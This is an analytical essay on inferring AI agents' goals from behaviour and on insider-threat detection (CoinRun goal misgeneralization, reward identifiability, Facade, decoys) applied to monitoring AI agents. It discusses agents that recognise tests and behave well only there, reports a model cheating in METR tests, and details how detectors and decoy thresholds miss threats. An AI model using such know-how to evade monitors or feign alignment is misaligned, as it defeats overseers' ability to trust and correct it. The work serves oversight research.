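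The more serious kind of ambiguity, which Amin and Singh call *experimental*, arises when two reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some environments, but the observer has seen the agent only in environments where they lead to the same behaviour. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid always takes a shortest path to a square $x$. It may care only about $x$, or it may also get a smaller reward from another square, $y$, and pass through $y$ whenever a shortest path allows it. Moving the walls shows which is true. In a second grid, the agent's route shows that it values $y$, and in a third it goes to $y$ when $y$ is at most 4 steps away and $x$ is at least 11.

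Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly which reward functions remain indistinguishable in a fixed environment even with infinite data. One way to change a reward function without changing the behaviour is *potential shaping*:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, and $\Phi$ can be almost any function of the state. Ignoring the discount, suppose $\Phi$ is 5 whenever the backup agent holds an access key and 0 otherwise. The agent then gains 5 points for getting a key and loses 5 for giving it up. Over a job that starts and ends without a key, these points cancel, so the agent has no reason to act differently. An observer therefore can't tell from behaviour whether getting the key is rewarding in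 itself or only helps towards a later reward.

A second change alters the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same. If an action leads to each of two outcomes half the time, rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of 0 and 2, so an agent that maximises its average reward will behave the same way with either pair.

An agent that makes some mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one, which shows only which action it prefers. An agent like the one in Baker and colleagues' model makes a mistake less often when it would lose more reward by making it, so the frequency of its mistakes shows how strongly it prefers one action to another. Skalse and colleagues prove that if we know such an agent's whole policy, only the two changes above remain possible. If we know only its trajectories, the rewards for anything it had no way of reaching, such as selling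 records to a buyer who never appeared, can also take any value.

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to know. If the company wants to predict how its agent will behave in the same job under the same conditions, any reward function that fits the record is good enough. The ambiguity matters if the agent's actions start to have different consequences, for example because a new permission lets it send files outside the company. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly may then imply almost anything about the situations that have changed. This result depends on letting the reward for an action vary with where the action leads.

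### When the coin moved

The CoinRun agent that ran past its coin shows that a trained system can have this kind of hidden difference. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; presented at a conference in 2022) describes the experiments. The game gave the agent 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. A program generated many different levels, so the agent had to learn to deal with enemies and obstacles and could not just memorise a route. When the researchers moved the coin from its usual place against the right-hand wall to random places, the agent kept these skills but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

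Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and counted coins. They trained their agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A coin often lies on the way to the end, so this rate doesn't show that the agent had partly learned the intended goal. A simple program that only moved and jumped to the right collected the coin in 55.50%. The researchers think the trained agent may have done slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay in view behind it.

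"Running to the end" could describe more than one goal. The agent might have been heading for the wall, or it might have been moving right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through it every time, so it was not aiming for the wall. The researchers also examined the part of the system that estimates how much reward lies ahead, which training uses to improve the agent's choices. Its estimates were highest next to the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. The reward estimates therefore favoured the wall, while the part that chose the actions favoured moving right, and neither favoured the coin.

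In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. A preference for lines would have fitted its training just as well.

These were small systems playing simple games, so we can't infer from them how often today's AI agents learn a wrong goal. But the result shows that an agent can perform very well on the reward its designers chose while pursuing something else, and that its training record may not reveal this.

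Langosco and colleagues found that randomising the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of coins placed elsewhere. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level during training, and the agent learned to pursue coins throughout the level.

Armstrong and colleagues gave the agent more information after training. Their program explored 50 CoinRun levels in which the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward, and produced two candidate goals: getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person could pick the intended goal by comparing two pictures, which supplies one bit of information. After further training on that goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of new levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two goals, without a person's choice,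 collected it in 65.42%. The researchers' algorithm is proprietary, and CoinRun is an easy case for it because two candidate goals were enough to include the right one.

### How many situations are enough

An observer who suspects that an agent has one of two goals can look for a situation where those goals call for different actions. Employers do this when they plant decoy files that no honest employee has a reason to open. Amin and Singh prove that a few well-chosen situations can be enough even when the list of possible goals is long.

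Suppose an experimenter could decide where every action leads from every state. The experimenter would group the states into pairs and let the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair, which would show which of the two it values more. One experiment covers all the pairs and halves the number of candidates for the agent's favourite state. With 1,000 states, ten experiments identify the favourite, and ten more identify the state it values least.

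In each remaining state, the experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying there and a lottery between its best and worst states. Suppose the agent takes the lottery when the chance of the best state is 50% but refuses it when the chance is 25%. On a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, the agent values its present state between 0.25 and 0.5. Each new experiment halves this range for every state at once, so seven experiments determine all the values to within 0.01. With the earlier ones, that makes 27 experiments. A million states would take only 47, because the number of experiments grows with the logarithm of the number of states.

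No real experimenter has such powers. The method also requires seeing what the agent would do in every state, but one trajectory shows only the states the agent visited. Amin and Singh therefore also consider an experimenter who can only build walls on a 10-by-10 grid. One square gives the agent a reward of 10 and five others give 1. When the experimenter used a single maze, the largest error in the estimated rewards averaged more than 5, even for the best of many attempts. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who always picks the most informative maze next will learn nearly as much as one with the best possible plan, using slightly more experiments.

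Two environments can sometimes be enough to identify the goal if the agent's choices vary in a known way. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) consider an agent that maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. It takes every action sometimes, and better actions more often. On a grid with 100 squares and four moves, there are 400 unknown rewards, one for each move from each square. An observer can measure how often the agent makes each move, but the four frequencies on a square must add up to 1, so only three per square are independent. These 300 numbers leave 100 unknowns, one for each square.

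Cao and colleagues show that the missing numbers are the values of the squares, where a square's value is the reward the agent can expect from there onwards. From one environment, an observer can't tell whether the agent makes a move for its immediate reward or for what it can reach afterwards. A second environment changes what the agent can reach but not the reward for each move. If the two environments differ enough, the observer can work out every reward except for a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect behaviour. Watching two agents with the same rewards but different levels of patience can also work, since they give different weight to the future.

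Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "differ enough" into a condition that a computer can check. For two environments with the same $n$ states, the observer builds a matrix from their transition probabilities and discount factors. The rewards are identifiable, up to a constant, exactly when the rank of this matrix (the number of independent columns) is $2n - 1$. For three environments, a similar matrix must have rank $3n - 1$. In one test on a 100-square grid, the agent's chosen move was replaced by a move to a random neighbouring square 40% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other. The condition held, and the researchers recovered the rewards.

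Sometimes no number of environments is enough to identify an agent's rewards. Suppose a wind blows across a grid and the agent can't influence its direction. The agent may get more reward when the wind blows from the north, but this never affects its choices. As long as the wind stays out of its control, the observer loses little by not knowing about the extra reward. In a windy grid with 400 states, watching the agent under four different wind patterns was enough to work out the best policy for any other pattern.

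The missing information would matter if the agent later gained control of the wind. Similarly, an AI agent that has never been able to affect whether anyone monitors it has had no chance to show whether it would prefer to go unmonitored. Its past behaviour might predict its future work very well until it gains that ability, but poorly afterwards.

An observer who considers fewer goals can need less evidence. In a model of a company's investments, Rolland and colleagues could not, in general, identify the rewards from behaviour in two environments. Once they assumed that the rewards combined three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), they could identify them exactly. This is similar to deciding in advance that an agent wants either to repair a backup or to steal a database. If the agent wants something else, the observer's conclusion will be wrong.

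All these methods rely on the agent having the same goal in every environment. That is doubtful for an agent built on a language model, which takes much of its goal from its instructions. Giving it a different task may change its goal as well as its situation.

### A wrong goal or bad planning

The methods also assume that the agent is fairly good at getting what it wants, or that the observer knows what kinds of mistakes it makes. Without such an assumption, an agent that deletes a live database might have meant to destroy it, or might have been trying to repair it and failed. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behaviour can settle this by itself.

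They divide an agent into a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy, so that $p(R) = \pi$. The planner includes all the agent's skill and biases. Since we observe only $\pi$, we can choose any reward function and find a planner that produces the observed policy from it. The table gives four explanations that fit any behaviour by the backup agent equally well.

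| What the agent is supposed to want | How it is supposed to plan |
|---|---|
| Working backups | Sensibly, with some mistakes |
| The exact opposite | So badly that it always does what serves its goal worst |
| Nothing | It follows a fixed rule whatever its goal |
| To take exactly the actions it takes | It always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

Testing the agent in more environments doesn't help, because each of these explanations can cover its behaviour in every environment.

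Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The second explanation only adds two minus signs to the first, one to the reward function and one to the planner, so the two are about equally simple. The last two need little more than the policy itself. A realistic account of a person's goals and biases needs much more detail, including how strong each bias is. In one experiment, for example, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

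Two theories that make all the same predictions are equally good for predicting, but not for learning what someone wants so that we can help them get it. *preferences as an instinctive stance* makes this distinction, arguing that we attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy those preferences, not to predict behaviour better. This is a reply to the objection that the same reasoning would make simplicity useless in physics, which nobody concludes, even though we could describe physics with backwards laws and a rule that reverses their effects.

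Another objection concerns the last two explanations, which include the whole policy. If the shortest way to write down the policy is to write down the true goal and planner and then run them, these explanations contain the true one and can't be shorter than it. I think this is a good objection for an agent whose behaviour comes from a compact goal and a planner. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that people have such a simple structure, since what we regard as rational varies between cultures and even between the answers one person gives. In any case, the objection doesn't address the explanation with two minus signs.

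Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that we can never know what others want. People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from behaviour alone. For example, we assume that someone who keeps failing at chess is trying to win. We can make similar assumptions about AI agents and check some of them separately. If an agent reliably tells test data from live data when its instructions require it, it is less likely to have deleted live data by confusing the two. This inference still assumes that the agent was using that skill when it deleted the data.

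*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes work in which researchers added known human tendencies, such as avoiding risk or giving too much weight to the near future, to their models of how people choose. One such study confirmed that a wrong model can lead to large errors about people's rewards, and that a better model reduces them. Other researchers tried to learn the model from data before inferring the rewards, but ran into serious practical difficulties.

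### Agents that can recognise a test

Varying the situation helps only if the agent behaves in the experiment as it would elsewhere. The CoinRun agent gave no sign of treating test levels differently from others. But a language model may notice from its instructions and surroundings that a company's files look invented or that a task looks designed to test it.

The mathematics of Skalse and colleagues shows why testing reveals much less about an agent's goal if the agent can tell tests from real work. A test and the real situation it imitates are then two different states. The agent never reaches the real state during testing, so its test behaviour is compatible with any rewards there. Even an unlimited number of tests would fit both an agent that always wants working backups and one that wants them only in tests.

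Imperfect recognition is less of a problem, provided that different tests have different weaknesses. Suppose a company gives an agent 200 tests. A misaligned agent would recognise each test with a probability of 95% and behave well in it, and would reveal its goal in 30% of the tests it failed to recognise. If it recognises each test independently of the others, its chance of passing all 200 is

$$(0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.7)^{200} \approx 0.05$$

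If honest agents always pass, a perfect record has a likelihood ratio of about 0.05 and is good evidence that the agent is honest. If one agent in 100 is misaligned, a perfect record lowers the probability of misalignment from 1% to about 0.05%. But if all the tests share one sign that they are tests, and a misaligned agent has a 95% chance of noticing it, the agent's chance of passing them all is about 95% and the probability of misalignment stays at almost 1%. The company would learn more from a few tests made in different ways than from hundreds of copies of the same design.

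GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly openly in METR's 2026 tests. This shows that being tested did not stop the model from cheating, but not that it would behave the same way in ordinary work. If a model treats some tasks as a game, as METR suggested, it might behave worse in a test than in a real job. Test results could therefore make a model look either better or worse than it is.

Records of real work avoid this difficulty, but the observer can't choose what happens in them. A company can wait years for a situation in which two goals would lead to different actions, and if the wrong goal is dangerous, the company may not want to discover it during real work.

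### Does an agent have one true goal?

All of this assumes that there is a fact about which goal an agent has. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt this in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They criticise a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, which says that a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by supposing that it is trying to achieve that goal. By this definition, a mouse that keeps moving towards a piece of cheese is directed towards cheese, and a mouse that wanders at random is not.

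Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections use unusual cases. If a maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for finding cheese, so a wandering mouse behaves no differently from one looking for cheese. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, any movement is an optimal way of reaching the black hole. MacDermott and colleagues partly answer this by proving that a system can't be goal-directed towards something it has no influence over. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that whether this result covers the black hole depends on how we choose to model the situation.

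Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, food in general, or cheese now but not tomorrow. We can always add another condition to a goal and ask whether the mouse's goal includes it. A second mouse adds to the difficulty, since each mouse may act on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become impractical. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a particular model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

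They acknowledge the practical reply that these measures may still be useful even if goals are elusive in theory, and they largely accept it. A stronger reply is that an observer rarely needs to know the complete goal. The company needs to know whether its agent would keep its copy of the database after someone else had fixed the nightly job, and whether it would give the records to a buyer. The answers don't depend on how anyone describes the agent's goal, so the company doesn't have to know whether the agent wants working backups in general or only this backup. The definition of intention by Ward and colleagues also relies on questions about what an agent would do. Two descriptions of a goal that predict the same behaviour in every situation the company cares about are equally good for its purposes.

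The experiments with mazes support a limited version of this view. Langosco and colleagues measured whether an agent's route looked more like the pursuit of some goal or like a fixed set of movements. An agent that went to wherever the goal was and an agent that went to the goal's old location both scored 0.9999 out of 1 for goal pursuit. An agent that had memorised one route, and moved at random when it started somewhere else, scored only 0.07. The scores separated the two agents that were pursuing a goal from the one that wasn't, but they could not show which of the two was going to the right place, because that depends on what the designers intended.

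The company still has to judge which situations matter. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather study agents in realistic simulations, watching how their behaviour develops without first assigning them a goal. But they admit that a simulation is useful only to the extent that it resembles real life, and that people may later use AI agents in ways nobody thought to simulate.

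## What insider-threat detection has found

Robert Hanssen worked for the FBI, which catches foreign spies in the United States. Between 1979 and 2001 he repeatedly sold its secrets to the Soviet Union and later to Russia. He was an *insider*, a person with legitimate access to an organisation's systems and information. The inspector general of the US Department of Justice investigated why the FBI took so long to catch him and published the findings in *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003).

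Hanssen took most of the secrets he sold in his last two years as a spy from the FBI's computerised case files, where he made thousands of searches for sensitive information his job did not require. He also searched for his own name, his home address and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians, to check that nobody was investigating him. The system could produce a record of these searches, but the FBI reviewed such records only after someone alleged wrongdoing. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, had told a supervisor about $5,000 in unexplained cash at Hanssen's home, but the supervisor dismissed the concern.

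Many of Hanssen's other acts fitted his job. He twice worked in the FBI's Soviet Analytical Unit, where he had a good reason to read about the bureau's Soviet sources. When he did something stranger, people accepted an innocent explanation. He once tried to install password-breaking software on his FBI computer and told a security manager that he needed it to connect a colour printer. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that his day-to-day behaviour did not suggest espionage. His many security breaches showed that he was unfit to handle secrets, but not necessarily that he was a spy.

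Hanssen's searches for his own address and exchange sites were much more revealing. A counterintelligence agent may need to read about a spy case, but hardly anyone has an innocent reason to look up both his own home and a spy's exchange sites. The inspector general's office concluded that an audit would have marked Hanssen as worth investigating. Ambiguity therefore explains only part of the FBI's failure, because the bureau also had revealing evidence that nobody read.

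The FBI also spent a long time investigating a CIA officer for crimes that turned out to be Hanssen's. It found no conclusive evidence but became convinced that the officer was guilty, partly because some of his behaviour was ambiguous or suspicious. The FBI later exonerated him.

### How detectors work

The simplest detectors use rules. A company might raise an alert whenever someone copies more than 1,000 customer records to a removable drive. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), rules work well for specific, well-understood threats but adapt poorly when the threats change, and experts have to write them.

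Other detectors learn what is normal and flag departures from it. Some compare people's behavior with their own past behavior. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) describes one that keeps a running average of how often each user logs in and how much data they download, and also compares how much data they export with the exports of others in similar roles. Sequence models learn the order in which each person usually does things and flag a series of actions that would be improbable for that person.

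All these comparisons estimate how likely an honest employee would be to behave this way, the denominator of the likelihood ratio. They usually don't estimate the numerator, how likely a malicious employee would be to do the same. An employee who moves to a new project may behave very unusually for a week, but a thief would have no particular reason to behave the same way.

### A hundred commands at a time

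A masquerader is someone who uses another person's computer account. In *Computer Intrusion*, Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001) tested six ways of detecting masqueraders. They recorded the first 15,000 commands that each of about 70 people entered on the Unix operating system. For privacy, they kept only the command names and left out details such as file names.

The researchers randomly chose 50 of 70 people as targets and inserted commands from the other 20 into the targets' records. They trained each detector on a target's first 5,000 commands and used it to classify the rest in blocks of 100. Each block came entirely from the target or entirely from someone else, and 4.74% came from someone else. The researchers did not know which blocks these were while analysing the data.

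The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio of a flag.

| Method | What it looks for | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Commands new to this user, especially ones few people use | 39.4% | 1.4% | 28 |
| Hybrid multistep Markov | Unusual sequences, or unusual frequencies if many commands are rare | 49.3% | 3.2% | 15 |
| IPAM | Commands that the previous command does not predict | 41.1% | 2.7% | 15 |
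| Bayes one-step Markov | Unusual steps from one command to the next | 69.3% | 6.7% | 10 |
| Sequence-Match | Runs of ten commands unlike the user's earlier runs | 36.8% | 3.7% | 10 |
| Compression | Commands that a file-compression program cannot shorten much using the user's past | 34.2% | 5.0% | 7 |

The researchers set four of the methods to a target false-positive rate of 1%, and none achieved it. When the researchers adjusted the thresholds afterwards, even the best methods missed about 70% of the inserted blocks at a false-positive rate of 1%, and about 30% at a rate of 5%.

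One masquerader repeatedly used the commands "sed", "ln" and "sh" in that order. The account's owner had used all three before, so a detector that checked for new commands did not flag them. But methods based on transitions between commands gave those blocks of commands high scores, because the owner had never gone from "sed" to "ln" or from "ln" to "sh".

With the false-positive rate fixed at 1%, most methods caught 15% to 30% of the masqueraders after one block of commands, and 40% to 50% after about ten. If the blocks had been independent, a method that caught 20% after one block would have caught 89% after ten. A masquerader whose habits resemble the owner's in one block will probably resemble them in the others, so each new block adds less evidence than an independent one would. False alarms also tended to come in long runs, like those from the credential rotation tasks.

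The inserted people were doing their own ordinary work, not attacking anything, and Schonlau and colleagues chose them because this made detection harder. The experiment measures how well a detector can identify who is typing, which is useful if someone has stolen an account. It does not test whether a detector can catch someone like Hanssen, who used his own account for the wrong purpose. In a follow-up, *Masquerade Detection Using Truncated Command Lines*, Maxion and Townsend wrote that it was unclear why such detectors had limited success, possibly because most reports do not explain where the errors come from.

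### Thieves inserted into a real company

*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) describes a larger project and its system, PRODIGAL. The project used records from a real business with about 5,500 users, each of whom produced around 1,000 recorded actions a day. An independent team wrote simulated attacks based on real cases and added them to the records of suitable users. In the main scenario, three employees used instant messages and email to plan the theft of company secrets and start a rival firm.

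The project measured over 100 features of each person's activity, such as how many files they copied to removable drives. It compared these measurements with several baselines, including the whole company and the person's work group. Comparing them with the same person's other days gave the best results.

In September 2012, simulated attacks involved 13 users and covered 98 user-days, where a user-day is one user's activity on one day. These were about 0.08% of the user-days the detectors judged. Each detector ranked the user-days from most to least suspicious. The table shows how many of the 98 appeared near the top of two rankings.

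| Detector | Top 50 | Top 500 | Top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General anomaly detector, comparing each day with the person's other days | 2 | 3 | 72 |
| Detector for one scenario, an ambitious leader who recruits others to steal secrets | 9 | 43 | 48 |

The general detector did far better on a common overall measure, ranking a random attack day above a random innocent one 97% of the time, against 81% for the scenario detector. But a company with time to check 500 days would have found 43 attack days with the scenario detector and only three with the general one. The scenario detector's designers had specified what the thief wanted and how a thief would get it. This gave them an estimate of the numerator of the likelihood ratio, which the general detector lacked.

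They had not seen the simulated attacks in advance, but their scenario happened to be similar. Because it was so specific, the detector ignored the 33 of 98 attack days that did not fit its assumptions. A detector that looked for suspicious web use did badly in the same trial because the attacks involved little of it.

PRODIGAL also scored users a month at a time. One method placed all six of October's simulated attackers in the most suspicious 5% of users. That is a good ranking, but 5% of this company is about 275 people, nearly all of them innocent. Senator and colleagues see such rankings as a first stage that shows analysts where to look. They think analysts often need other information, such as project assignments and personnel records, to explain what they find.

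### Sessions, users and the length of the window

PRODIGAL used different methods for days and months, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the record's length. Direct comparisons are rare. *RMSL* (2025) points out that most researchers judge sequences of behaviour rather than single behaviours, for which examples labelled as good or bad are scarce.

One of the closest studies is *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (Elbasheer and Akinfaderin, 2025), although its smallest unit is a login session rather than a single event. It draws on the CERT data, a widely used set of artificial records from an imaginary company. The researchers trained two versions of a neural network on innocent behaviour, one with each login session as a separate record and the other with each user's sessions in order.

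Both versions were tested on 384 users, 174 of whom were malicious. With one method of setting the threshold, the version that treated sessions separately detected 75% of the malicious users and wrongly flagged 24% of the innocent ones. The version with ordered sessions detected 95% and wrongly flagged 1.4%. The likelihood ratio of a flag therefore rose from about 3 to about 66 with the same kind of network and threshold method.

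This is good evidence for keeping a user's actions together, but the test set was very unrealistic, because 45% of the users were malicious. In another test, a transformer caught all five malicious users and wrongly flagged seven of 120 innocent ones. The edition of the CERT data used for that test contains 3,995 innocent users. At the same rate, the transformer would flag about 233 of them, and only 2% of its flags would be correct. The records also cover up to 501 days, so testing on them measures how well a detector can identify a thief in retrospect rather than how early.

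A detection window can be too short or too long. *AnyThreat* (Haidar, Gaber and Kovalchuk, 2018) divided the CERT records into four-hour periods. It argues that a few minutes contain too little evidence, while over days or weeks normal activity obscures the malicious part. Its detector compared employees with others in the same role and found about 87.5% of the threats, with a false-positive rate of 3.36%. A threat counted as found if the detector flagged any part of it.

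A detector may not need the order of events either. In the CERT data, much of the malicious activity falls into a few very unusual periods. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) found that scoring each period separately and giving most weight to the highest scores could identify whole campaigns. This resembles the result with the dot in the maze, where the latest move alone was usually enough.

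*Image-based Insider Threat Detection via Geometric Transformation* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates what a person's history adds to a single action. Using a removable drive on an office computer after work can be normal, but it looks malicious if the same person also uploads files to WikiLeaks. The upload provides most of the evidence, and it also changes how we interpret the use of the drive.

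### From test data to real work

Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024), who ran the most demanding real-world test, doubt that results from the CERT data apply to large companies. Their paper, *Facade*, describes a system that Google has used since 2018 to detect insider threats. They object that the CERT data's creators generated innocent behaviour by random sampling, which makes it much more predictable than the behaviour of real employees. A detector tested on this data may therefore seem to raise fewer false alarms than it would at a real company. Even so, researchers using the data often report false-positive rates of about 1%. At a company with 10 million events a day, even a rate of 0.1% would produce 10,000 false alarms daily.

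*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (Stamp, 2022) reports how a detector performed in a test and then in real work. The detector judged single commands that used programs supplied with Windows, which attackers can misuse but the operating system and its administrators also need. In the test, it caught 99% of the malicious commands, and more than 99% of its flags were correct. In a separate trial, it caught all 83 malicious commands, while Microsoft's own security software caught eight. That trial included no innocent commands, so it could not show whether the detector raised false alarms.

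Stamp then ran the detector on live commands from many clients' computers, and it raised far more false alarms than expected. Citing Axelsson's argument, Stamp attributed this to the rarity of malicious commands. A rough calculation shows how large the effect can be. The project had balanced its data with artificial malicious examples. If half the test commands were malicious, the published averages imply a false-positive rate of about 0.24%. At that rate, if one live command in 100,000 is malicious, a million commands would produce about 2,400 false alarms and ten true ones.

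The base rate explains why false alarms outnumber real ones, but the clients' innocent commands may also have differed from those in the test, which would have raised the false-positive rate itself. Stamp recommends against sending such a detector's alerts directly to analysts, at least without further filtering. *Rising From the Ashes*, a June 2026 review of AI agents in cybersecurity, reports that both rules and learned models still produce far more false positives than analysts can examine.

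### What Google can tell from a single access

Facade evaluates single events, such as opening a document or querying a database table, with very few false alarms. This makes it the best evidence in this field against the claim that an observer always needs a series of actions to detect a threat.

Facade compares a description of the person with a description of the document or table. It describes the person by their type of job, how long they have worked at Google and, above all, the colleagues they meet, review code with or share a manager with. It describes the document or table by the people who have used it recently. The score is low if the two descriptions fit together and high if they don't.

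Facade needs no examples of real attacks. Its designers took billions of past accesses, nearly all of them innocent, and made artificial ones by pairing one employee's access with another employee's description. They then trained the system to tell the real pairs from the artificial ones. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, this training ranks an access $a$ by a person with context $c$ according to

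$$\frac{P(a)}{P(a\mid c)}$$

This resembles the likelihood ratios in earlier sections. The denominator is the probability that someone in that person's position would make the access, and the numerator is the probability that a randomly chosen employee, who stands in for the thief, would make it.

Suppose a plan for a new chip receives one in 100,000 of all accesses at the company, one in 1,000 of the accesses by the chip's designers, and one in 10 million of those by advertising salespeople. The ratio of the company-wide share to the group's share is 0.01 for a designer and 100 for a salesperson. The recorded action is the same, but by this measure it is 10,000 times as suspicious when a salesperson opens the plan.

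To test Facade, 15 Google employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work, such as plans for a new device or unpublished AI research. Investigators traced 980 log events to these simulated attacks. Facade had to find them among the activity of more than 100,000 people, who produced about 10 billion events a year even after Google had removed duplicates.

Analysts checking events from most to least suspicious would have found the first attack event after examining fewer than three events in a million, a false-positive rate below 0.0003%. They would have found four attack events after examining one event in 100,000, and events from three of the four groups of attackers after examining one in 10,000.

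These rates are extremely low, but so are the corresponding detection rates, since four events are only 0.4% of the 980. The low detection rates matter less than it seems, because finding one event can start an investigation that uncovers the others. Many of the other events were ordinary steps, such as looking up colleagues in the company directory, which neither Facade nor an analyst could easily have connected with an attack.

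The number of alarms was a more serious problem. Google had 10 billion events a year, or about 27 million a day, so examining one in 10,000 would mean about 2,700 investigations a day. Kantchelian and colleagues concluded that continuously checking single events was too expensive to rely on by itself.

They therefore combined each person's events from the previous seven days. Facade groups similar events, takes the highest score in each group and adds these scores. Opening 50 similar files then counts for little more than opening one, but several different kinds of unusual access add up. This avoids counting events that share one explanation as independent evidence, the mistake that made the credential rotation tasks look so suspicious. At ten investigations a day, which is a false-positive rate below 0.01% of the workforce, analysts would have found three or four of the 15 attackers. Adding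 up all the scores, averaging them or taking only the highest required far more investigations to find as many.

Facade shows that a single action can be strong evidence if the observer knows a great deal about the person and the file. It falls between action-level and trajectory-level monitoring because it does not need the person's earlier steps in the same attack, but its description of normal access comes from a year of other people's actions.

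The test also suited Facade because the attackers had instructions to look outside their own area of work. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that Facade can't detect an employee who misuses files directly related to their job, and Google relies on other defences for that. A system like Facade would probably have found little wrong with Hanssen's reading about Soviet sources while he worked in the Soviet Analytical Unit. It might well have flagged his later searches, made when he was the FBI's liaison at the State Department and had no need for the files. This is an inference from how the system works, since nobody has tested it on his records.

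A high score also doesn't show whether the employee is a thief or a victim. Facade also looks for accesses by honest employees who have been tricked, or by someone using an employee's stolen password. These accesses can do just as much harm as a thief's, even though the employee has no wrong goal.

### Decoys and second chances

A company can also gather evidence by planting decoys, such as files or controls that look real but that nobody needs for their work. Security researchers call these honeypots. An honest employee may still use one by accident, so the company has to decide how many times someone must use a decoy to warrant a response.

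*When Suspicion Adds Up* (Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) models this choice mathematically. Each person is either honest or malicious throughout the monitoring period, and interacts with decoys at random times. Honest and malicious people do so at different rates, and the rate of returning to a decoy can differ from the rate of finding a new one. The company flags anyone who reaches a fixed number of interactions before the period ends.

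A simplified version, in which earlier interactions don't affect later ones, shows the trade-off. If a person touches decoys $m$ times on average during the period, then

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-e^{-m}, \qquad P(\text{at least two}) = 1-(1+m)e^{-m}$$

Suppose malicious insiders average two interactions and honest employees average 0.05.

| Interactions required | Malicious insiders flagged | Honest employees flagged | Likelihood ratio |
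|---|---|---|---|
| One | 86% | 4.9% | 18 |
| Two | 59% | 0.12% | 490 |

Requiring a second interaction cuts false alarms to a fortieth, but the company misses the 27% of malicious insiders who touch a decoy exactly once. It could compensate by planting more decoys or watching for longer. If this raised both averages by three-quarters, the two-interaction rule would catch 86% of malicious insiders and flag 0.36% of honest employees. That is still lower than the 4.9% flagged under the original one-interaction rule, but the improvement is much smaller than before. Mehrani and colleagues found that in some settings the advantage disappears once the company makes such adjustments, and that acting on the first interaction can be cheaper if a malicious insider would cause great damage and a false accusation would cost relatively little.

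*OrgForge-IT* (2026), a benchmark built from artificial company records, shows the same problem outside decoys. A rule that required several warning signs worked for two of its fictional insiders, one disgruntled and one malicious, but could not catch a third, Jordan, whose case consisted of one very clear event. *OrgForge-IT* links this to careless employees, such as a developer who accidentally publishes access keys, and recommends running separate rules for different threats at the same time. A rule that requires evidence of a wrong goal will often miss a harmful mistake, because a mistake may happen only once.

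### From employees to AI agents

All these studies monitored people, so applying their findings to AI agents requires inference. Some of the difficulties should be smaller with agents. When the FBI tried to find out who had betrayed two of its most valuable Soviet sources, its records were too poor to show which employees had had access to the cases. A company can record every command an agent runs, every file it opens and the instructions it received. The instructions are especially useful because they usually state the agent's task, so a monitor can compare each step with it. Facade has to infer what people are working on from their meetings and colleagues.

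A company can also repeat an agent's task under different conditions, which investigators could not do with Hanssen's work in 1987. An engineer can run the backup repair 1,000 times, count how often the agent opens the credentials file, then change the task and count again. These counts describe this agent's behavior. They give the rate for honest agents only if the engineer has some other reason to believe that this agent is honest, and if it behaves the same way in tests as in real work.

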